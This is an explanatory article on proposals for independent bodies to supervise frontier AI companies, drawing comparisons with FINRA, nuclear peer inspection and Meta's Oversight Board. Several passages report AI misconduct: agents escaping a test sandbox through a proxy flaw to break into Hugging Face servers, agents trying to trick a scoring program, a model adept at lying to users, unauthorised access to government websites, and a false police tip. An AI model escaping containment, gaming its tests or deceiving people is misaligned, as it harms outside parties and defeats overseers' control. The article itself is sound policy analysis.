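# Proposals for an independent body to supervise frontier AI companies: the models and their limits

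## What is a supervisory council for AI companies, and why is one being called for?

A supervisory council for AI companies would be a body, independent of those companies, that continuously monitors the developers of the most capable AI systems. It would go further than a single test or audit because it could demand information, inspect companies and require changes. The European Union has such a body, the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no equivalent in federal law. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed ways to create one.

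The proposals concern frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators identify these companies by how much computation they use to train a model, by their revenue, or by what the model can do.

A supervisor would look into decisions that the companies now make largely alone. The earliest is whether to start a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Anthropic recently postponed such a run by six weeks, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The next decision concerns internal deployment, a company's own use of a model before or without public release. A company can keep a model in its research department permanently, and a supervisor that looked only at releases would never see it. Release is the most visible decision. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra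 after internal tests found that the model was adept at lying to users, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Companies also make security decisions about how to protect models from theft and seal test environments. When responding to incidents, they decide whether to stop the model, whom to tell, and how soon.

### Five functions and many names

People who call for "oversight" of these decisions may have quite different jobs in mind. Setting standards means writing down what counts as safe enough, as a building code fixes how many exits a theatre needs. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do or tends to do, much as a laboratory crashes a car to measure the damage. Auditing means examining the company. An accountant checks whether a firm's books follow the rules, and an AI auditor would check whether a developer had really run the safety tests it promised. Licensing means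 requiring permission to act, which the issuing authority can take back, as with a driving licence. Enforcing means acting on violations, as when a food inspector finds rats and fines the restaurant or shuts the kitchen.

A body can perform one of these functions without the others. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models but cannot compel access to them. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model.

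A proposed body's name is a poor guide to what it would do, because journalists and politicians use "council", "board", "agency" and "watchdog" loosely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that, despite its name, would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Companies that both want a federal body can also want different things from it. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers. Anthropic asked for a new agency that could test models and block a release. OpenAI asked the government to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models by agreement with developers, and did not address whether CAISI should be able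 to halt anything. More useful questions are which of the five functions a body would perform, what it could do to a company that refused to cooperate, and whom it would answer to.

### From a Senate hearing to the summer of 2026

The best-known early call for such a body came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). Under his proposal, the agency could also revoke licences. Altman said lawmakers could set the threshold by computing power, but he preferred one based on what a model can do (The Washington Times, 2023).

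The senators differed on how strictly to regulate AI. Lindsey Graham favoured a system in which only certified AI programs could operate, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, took a milder position that day, asking that companies test their systems and disclose known risks before release, according to SecurityWeek. By September 2023 he also supported licensing, and he and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress never enacted it.

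Support for the principle did not extend to particular bills. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, OpenAI had resisted calls for regulation and lobbied against state bills in California. OpenAI's stated reason was that Congress should make the rules, rather than individual states. That position put little burden on the company while a divided Congress passed nothing.

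Leaders of AI companies were already proposing regulation before the events that most people now associate with the call for a supervisory council. By 17 July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each published a plan (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed over the US government's role in it. Nobody, including OpenAI, yet knew that OpenAI's models had just broken into another company.

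### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its commercial products carry. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps without human direction. They ran inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct route to the internet.

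The sandbox could fetch software packages through an intermediary program, and the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program to reach the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been using an improvised message board that week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

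Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and was the first to disclose it publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and said that the company did not know which model was behind it. The following account of events at OpenAI is that company's own. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network, but staff saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

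OpenAI could have known earlier that something was wrong. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet and using the message board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) recounts from OpenAI's 26 August technical report that a security tool raised an alert about the same board on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could go on. OpenAI conceded in the report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

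The company also largely controlled what outsiders could learn in the meantime. Three days after the admission, it promised a report but gave no timetable, according to Fortune (2026). It did let in three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) had explained the attack as a hunt for the test's solutions. But the investigators found that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, and then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, as Greenblatt summarised.

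Public authorities became involved only after the intrusion. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. A supervisor that had to be told of incidents promptly might have heard about the agents in May or June. It might still not have acted, since OpenAI's own staff looked at the June alert and thought it harmless.

By the end of September, according to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites in Australia and the United States without authorisation.

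On 9 September OpenAI reversed its position. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He asked Congress to have outsiders assess the most capable models against shared testing standards, tighten cybersecurity rules and require developers to report serious safety incidents. According to The Standard, the company also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. Three days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body the same month. On 30 November Amodei went further and suggested that the government be able to block training runs as well as releases. Axios reported that no new laws had passed in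 the eleven weeks since his first essay, and that the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

### The case for and against

The main argument for a supervisory council is that AI companies have a conflict of interest. A company that profits from releasing a model also judges whether the model is safe to release, and it does so while racing competitors. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that other industries do not work this way. Boeing does not decide alone whether a new aircraft may fly, drug companies do not make the final judgement on their own clinical trials, and listed companies do not sign off their own accounts. Both writers advocate a particular bill, the FRONTIER Act, but the comparison does not depend on it. Several former employees support the claim that the companies are racing. At a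 New York City Council hearing in October, people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the firms, while current staff said they were intensely focused on safety, according to an AP report carried by the Texas television station KSAT.

Freedman and Hadfield also claim that the public knows of the summer's failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, which is too strong for the Hugging Face case. The victim went public first, and its own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server. The claim fits Anthropic better. Its models had broken into three outside companies during tests months earlier, and Anthropic found out only when it went back through its records. Reporting rules would not have been enough there. Tam notes in *United States* that California has required large developers to report critical incidents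 since January 2026, but a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. That gap is the better argument for a supervisor that can look for incidents itself.

One group of opponents thinks that rules would come too early. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes new AI regulation and has dismissed warnings of existential risk as unscientific, though he also said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or aircraft. Johnson's point is an argument against legislators writing technical rules themselves, but a much weaker one against a specialist body, which most of the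 proposals would create.

A second objection is that supervision would protect the incumbents. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks's complaint is that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver could look like "moat digging". OpenAI responds that the rules should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models. This would deal with much of the cost problem, but it would leave out the smaller, downloadable models that some safety advocates also consider dangerous. Distrust of the companies'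 motives is not limited to one political side. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future wants Congress to act, and to take its advice from independent experts instead of the executives.

The last objection is that supervision would slow the country down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition. Delay is a serious drawback if the lead is that small, but Trump's own administration already imposes it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export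 controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. American developers can therefore lose weeks at the government's discretion, under a law written for another purpose. A statutory supervisor might delay more releases or fewer, but companies would at least know the grounds in advance.

### Four models

The proposals follow four broad models. An advisory council has the least legal force: it can publish its views and hold a company to its promises. Meta's Oversight Board, launched in 2019 to review the company's content decisions, is the obvious precedent. In the next model, the companies set up and fund a joint body that makes rules for its members, as American brokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a joint standards body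 with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

In another model, private assessors, or independent verification organisations, do the inspecting. The state licenses them, and developers must let them in. The fourth model is a public regulator, created by law, that can keep an AI model off the market. Some proposals combine the two. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills under consideration in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous AI models, and two would leave the testing to private organisations.

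## Can a council without legal powers change what a company does?

A council without legal powers can influence a company in two ways. The company may have agreed in advance to follow the council's decisions, or it may worry about what customers, investors and the public will think if it ignores them. AI companies have already set up several bodies that depend on such agreements, and in November 2023 one of these bodies tried to use its power.

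### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit to benefit all humanity. When it added a profit-making arm in 2019 to attract capital, the nonprofit's directors stayed in control. They owed shareholders no duty to increase profits, and they could dismiss the chief executive, a power that most of the councils proposed since then would not have.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, campaigned for his return alongside venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. Altman returned after five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. The directors had the authority to remove him, but they could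 not control the staff and investors the company depended on.

OpenAI later gave a narrower task to a Safety and Security Committee made up of board members. The committee can delay a model's release over safety concerns, but only if it hears about them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how OpenAI handled safety warnings at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass the findings on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and OpenAI's framework did not protect them from dismissal. If the group thought a risk was not real, it could recommend doing nothing. The directors therefore relied on people chosen by the chief executive for the information they needed to oversee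 him.

Caputo would borrow from the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause. OpenAI's board would have to approve appointments to the advisory group, which would have separate funding. These changes would help a warning reach the board, but they would not have saved the directors of 2023, who lost despite acting on what they knew.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that the committee influences releases, because OpenAI presented the decision as its own. A better test would be a case in which the committee stopped a model that management wanted to release.

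### Anthropic's trust

TIME reported that after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel spent Thanksgiving telling worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five members have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

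The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock that pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which they would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust could appoint four of seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to work through the directors they choose.

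The trust may not fully control that majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated rewrite of an AP report, the trust elects three directors by itself but only nominates a fourth, whom the board's nominating committee must also accept. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent of management. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, and that the company is using the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. If the HeadTopics account is right, the exemption lets her help vet the nominee the trust needs for its majority.

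Founders and shareholders can also abolish the trust. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. According to NPR, abolishing it now requires all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. This is a real safeguard, since a single founder could block abolition. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could side against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model a couple of months for extra tests. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. At OpenAI, employees with shares to protect helped bring Altman back.

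The trust has also been hard for outsiders to judge. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) complained in July that the trust's governing agreement was not public and that its trustees served only one-year terms. The stock market filing has since revealed more about the structure, but experts told AP that it leaves Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

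By July, directors appointed by the trust held a majority on Anthropic's board. In September, the company still decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before release. Trustees choose directors and give advice but have no vote on individual models. The decision therefore can't fairly be called a failure of the trust, but the same limit makes the trust a poor substitute for a supervisor.

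### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The Accord leaves the checking to the companies, an approach Trump called "self-policing".

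The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. The clause sets no standard for how much monitoring is enough.

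An internal team will check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Each company will also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who test different things, and both could report success. An auditor may also hesitate to offend the company that pays it.

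Finally, an independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and make sure problems are fixed. This gives safety staff a route to the board, which is part of what Caputo wanted. However, the Accord does not protect them from dismissal. OpenAI already had such a committee. Anthropic's has two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard.

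None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings, report an incident to the government or delay a model when the auditor objects. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

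The Accord contained no duty to disclose incidents and repair the damage, but within three weeks the government wanted one. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group that Trump had announced on 4 October, then told AI companies that disclosing such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after the president had endorsed a voluntary system.

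### Meta's Oversight Board

The longest trial of an outside council comes from social media. Meta, then called Facebook, published a charter for its Oversight Board in 2019. It funded the Board through an irrevocable trust, initially of $130 million, so that the company could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. The company chose the first co-chairs and then chose the other early members with them. After that, the Board was to select its own members, and the trustees would formally appoint them.

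Users can appeal to the Board over Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta can refer cases itself. Under the charter, Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to respond to the recommendations publicly.

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record for a body that cannot impose fines. It is hard to know how much it proves, because the figure combines partial and full adoption and gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a costly change of policy.

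In its most famous case, the Board could decide what should happen to Trump's account but could not make Facebook explain how its product had given that account an audience. In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company had no rule allowing an indefinite suspension. It gave Facebook six months to decide on a proper penalty, and within a month the company chose a two-year suspension. During the case, Facebook declined to answer some of the Board's questions, including how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

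The main objection to using Meta's Oversight Board as a model is that it rules on posts, while Meta controls the decisions at the core of its business, such as how its feeds rank content and what products it builds. Meta can also change its content rules without the Board's permission. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but it had no power to reverse them.

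Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance and that the Board is far from perfect, but they argue that its structure would still suit AI companies. Each company would irrevocably fund an independent body. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed and staggered terms, and lose their seats only for cause. They would judge the company against standards it could not rewrite for convenience, such as international human rights law or principles to which it had committed itself. Anthropic has published such principles for Claude in a "constitution", which, as Yoshino and Lemos note, has no enforcement mechanism. An outside body could, for example, rule on whether Claude had followed the constitution in a particular case. Some of the body's decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

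Much of this design could transfer to AI, especially the protected funding and terms of office. Meta's record of compliance is less transferable, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing and it can take the post down again the next day, whereas delaying a model can cost a company months of revenue. Cases also reach the Oversight Board because users can see what happened to their posts, but nobody outside an AI company could appeal against a model that runs only in its research department.

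### A body that judges public answers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a council that would need less from the companies. The paper calls for every frontier company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for the decision to go ahead? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

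A small independent body would judge whether the replies were real answers. Each reply would need to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop work that someone had used or had tested under independent observation. A company that had never used or tested that power could still pass if it admitted this. A statement that safety is everyone's responsibility would fail. A better reply would name the executive who can halt a training run, and give the date she received that power and the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them.

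The body would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety research, public health, law and institutional investment. No company or fund that it judged would have a seat. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of their fellow members could remove them. AI companies and large investors would pay a levy into a common fund. No contributor could provide more than 20 per cent, so the body would need at least five contributors. It would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers and update them every six months. If no company or fund had taken part after two years, the body would dissolve.

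Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the proposed council to Sweden's Lagrådet, a group of senior judges who give a public opinion on bills before parliament votes. The government can ignore the judges, but it has to do so openly. The proposed council would not test models, inspect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or certify that anything was safe. The paper also proposes a supervisor inside each company with power to halt certain training runs and releases, but leaves that to a later contract and eventually to legislation. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its success.

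The case for starting with publicity is that a company should be able to reveal who holds power without giving away technical secrets or slowing down. The paper's hope is that customers would then reward it. A hospital that uses an AI system has to defend its decisions to patients, which would be easier if it could show who had checked the system. Investors and governments could ask the same questions before providing money. But if they do not, the paper concedes, the first company to answer takes on a burden and gets nothing in return. The paper also predicts that every company will express support and that many answers will be fluent and impossible to check.

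Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support both the hope and the worry. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. One company's public promise can evidently lead a rival to match it, at least when neither has to delay a model to keep it. But investors bought a record $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, by NPR's figures, even though its refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 for British testing was public and its share prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and that the company's own safeguards might prove inadequate. Investors may have had good reasons, but their purchases suggest that they would not withhold money over an unsatisfactory answer about safety.

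Publicity could plausibly get companies to reveal who can stop a model. It is much less likely to make one company stop while its competitors continue, because that company would lose ground and the others might build the same model anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, so under their plan the power to halt training and releases would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed up.

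### When consent is enough

Councils without legal powers have worked best when the company bound itself in advance and each decision had little effect on its business. Meta could not withdraw the Oversight Board's money, and it could obey a ruling on a single post without changing its business. OpenAI's directors had far more formal power but failed, because their decision threatened a company worth over $80 billion and the people with most to lose could force them to reverse it. Anthropic's trust is better protected, but it would face similar opposition if it sought a costly delay. The Accord gives outsiders no power that a company would need to resist.

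Even advocates of voluntary bodies do not think such bodies are sufficient. Caputo considers outside regulation necessary however well a company arranges its internal checks, and Yoshino and Lemos want legislation as well as councils. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw from its contract or move the work to another country. A voluntary council can start before Congress acts, and it may publish information that a later regulator would need. But it cannot assure a company that rivals will also stop, which is one reason Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards authority.

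## Could the companies regulate themselves through a joint body?

A joint body could hold competitors to the same rules, so a company that delayed a model would know its rivals faced the same delay. American stockbrokers have worked under such an arrangement since the late 1930s, and the main plans for an industry-run AI regulator are modelled on their present organisation, FINRA. A self-regulatory organisation like this writes rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules, usually while supervised by a public agency.

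### What FINRA can do, and why

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and other investments for customers. The firms fund it through fees based on their size and business. Federal law bars nearly all brokerage firms from dealing with the public unless they belong to a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is effectively the only one.

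FINRA files proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of the securities markets. The SEC can approve or reject them, and can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms every year and others less often. They can demand documents and sworn testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel its members. In 2021 it imposed a record $57 million fine on the trading app Robinhood, partly because outages had locked customers out during the market turmoil of March 2020.

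Most of this power comes from public law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect a fine. Firms pay because they would otherwise lose their membership, and with it their business. In 2024 another appeals court limited the power of expulsion. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast-track hearing, and the court found that a private body probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Without public law, FINRA could still write rules, collect fees and inspect firms that let its examiners in, but a firm that disliked the result could resign and stay in business.

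Even with these powers, FINRA and its predecessor failed to discover Bernard Madoff's enormous Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in December 2008, although they regularly examined his brokerage. Madoff, who had once sat on the predecessor's board, ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not regulate. An AI body that examined only models due for release would similarly fail to cover internal deployment.

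### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by the end of that year the owners of American nuclear plants had founded a different kind of body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No law requires them to belong, but all of them do. About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant to watch the staff at work and look for bad habits. Some inspectors are engineers and managers on loan from other operators.

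INPO grades each plant from one to five and keeps the grades confidential. At a private annual meeting, the heads of the operating companies learn how their peers did, so an executive with a badly run plant faces embarrassment in front of the industry. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the inspectors are too lenient. The operators also have a financial reason to cooperate, because the insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

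Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The utility's chairman and president left the next year, after a much harsher assessment from INPO.

AI companies share one of the nuclear operators' motives for cooperating. A disaster at one reactor could turn the public against all nuclear operators, much as the Hugging Face break-in led to calls for regulation of every frontier developer. But in INPO's early years the operators mostly served separate regions, so a visiting engineer from another utility posed little commercial threat. A Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's unreleased models would see a direct competitor's secrets, so an AI version of INPO would probably need to employ its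 own inspectors. It would also lack the insurance link, at least at first, because no federal law requires frontier AI companies to carry insurance as nuclear operators must for their plants.

### The Hassabis plan

The AI proposal most like FINRA is Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, a week before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He suggested that the United States create a Standards Body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

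The body would class any model that scored above certain thresholds on chosen benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, as frontier. The developer would submit the model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would consult the companies on the first tests, but Hassabis wants it eventually to write its own and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train models to pass them.

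Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. This requirement would apply to foreign models too, and to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasised this power.

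The plan therefore starts with a voluntary group of companies and ends with something like FINRA. The transition is the weak point, because Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. A company that opposed compulsory testing could keep finding faults in the tests. The plan also ties the review to release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing, so such a review might have come too late to prevent it.

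### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised the idea, according to Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The Trump administration also seemed interested. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials had already improvised controls twice that summer, first on Anthropic models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the plan for a federally supervised body stalled, according to Stan's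 *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

The companies continued without the government. Their working group had been meeting since July, and Altman argued that the leading laboratories had to create a standards body even if Washington did not back one, according to *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

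The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan. It would also turn the three companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali-language account of the plan. That alone would be useful, because it is easy to check whether a company has run a named test and published the score, but hard to show that it has broken a promise to test a model "thoroughly".

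The founders had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. One argument for doing so was that CAISI might lack the money and technical capacity to examine the most advanced ones. Prothom Alo also reports that the companies had approached two people about becoming chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump's White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden. Either would bring political experience but would not give the Authority any legal power. It is also unclear which other developers could join, and on what terms.

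The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Public reporting up to 4 December shows no launch. Companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The first auditors will therefore probably start work before the Authority can certify them.

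The Council on Foreign Relations analysts, two of whom formerly advised US agencies on AI, think a FINRA-style body is reasonable if it is designed well. They ask how it would stay independent of its funders, get access to models, handle secret findings, measure risk and win trust abroad. The table compares FINRA with the two AI plans on these five points and on membership, government oversight and sanctions.

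| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers serving the public | Voluntary review, later a condition of US deployment | Three founders; wider membership unclear |
| Government oversight | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Independence | Industry fees; public governors outnumber industry ones | Mostly industry money; some independent experts on the board | Unclear |
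| Access | Can demand records and testimony | Models up to 30 days before release | Undecided whether it will test models |
| Secret findings | National security rarely arises | Shares security testing with federal agencies | Unclear |
| Measurement | Conduct against written rules | Benchmarks, updated perhaps quarterly | Company promises turned into testable standards |
| Trust abroad | Regulates the US market | Meant as a start for international standards | Unclear |
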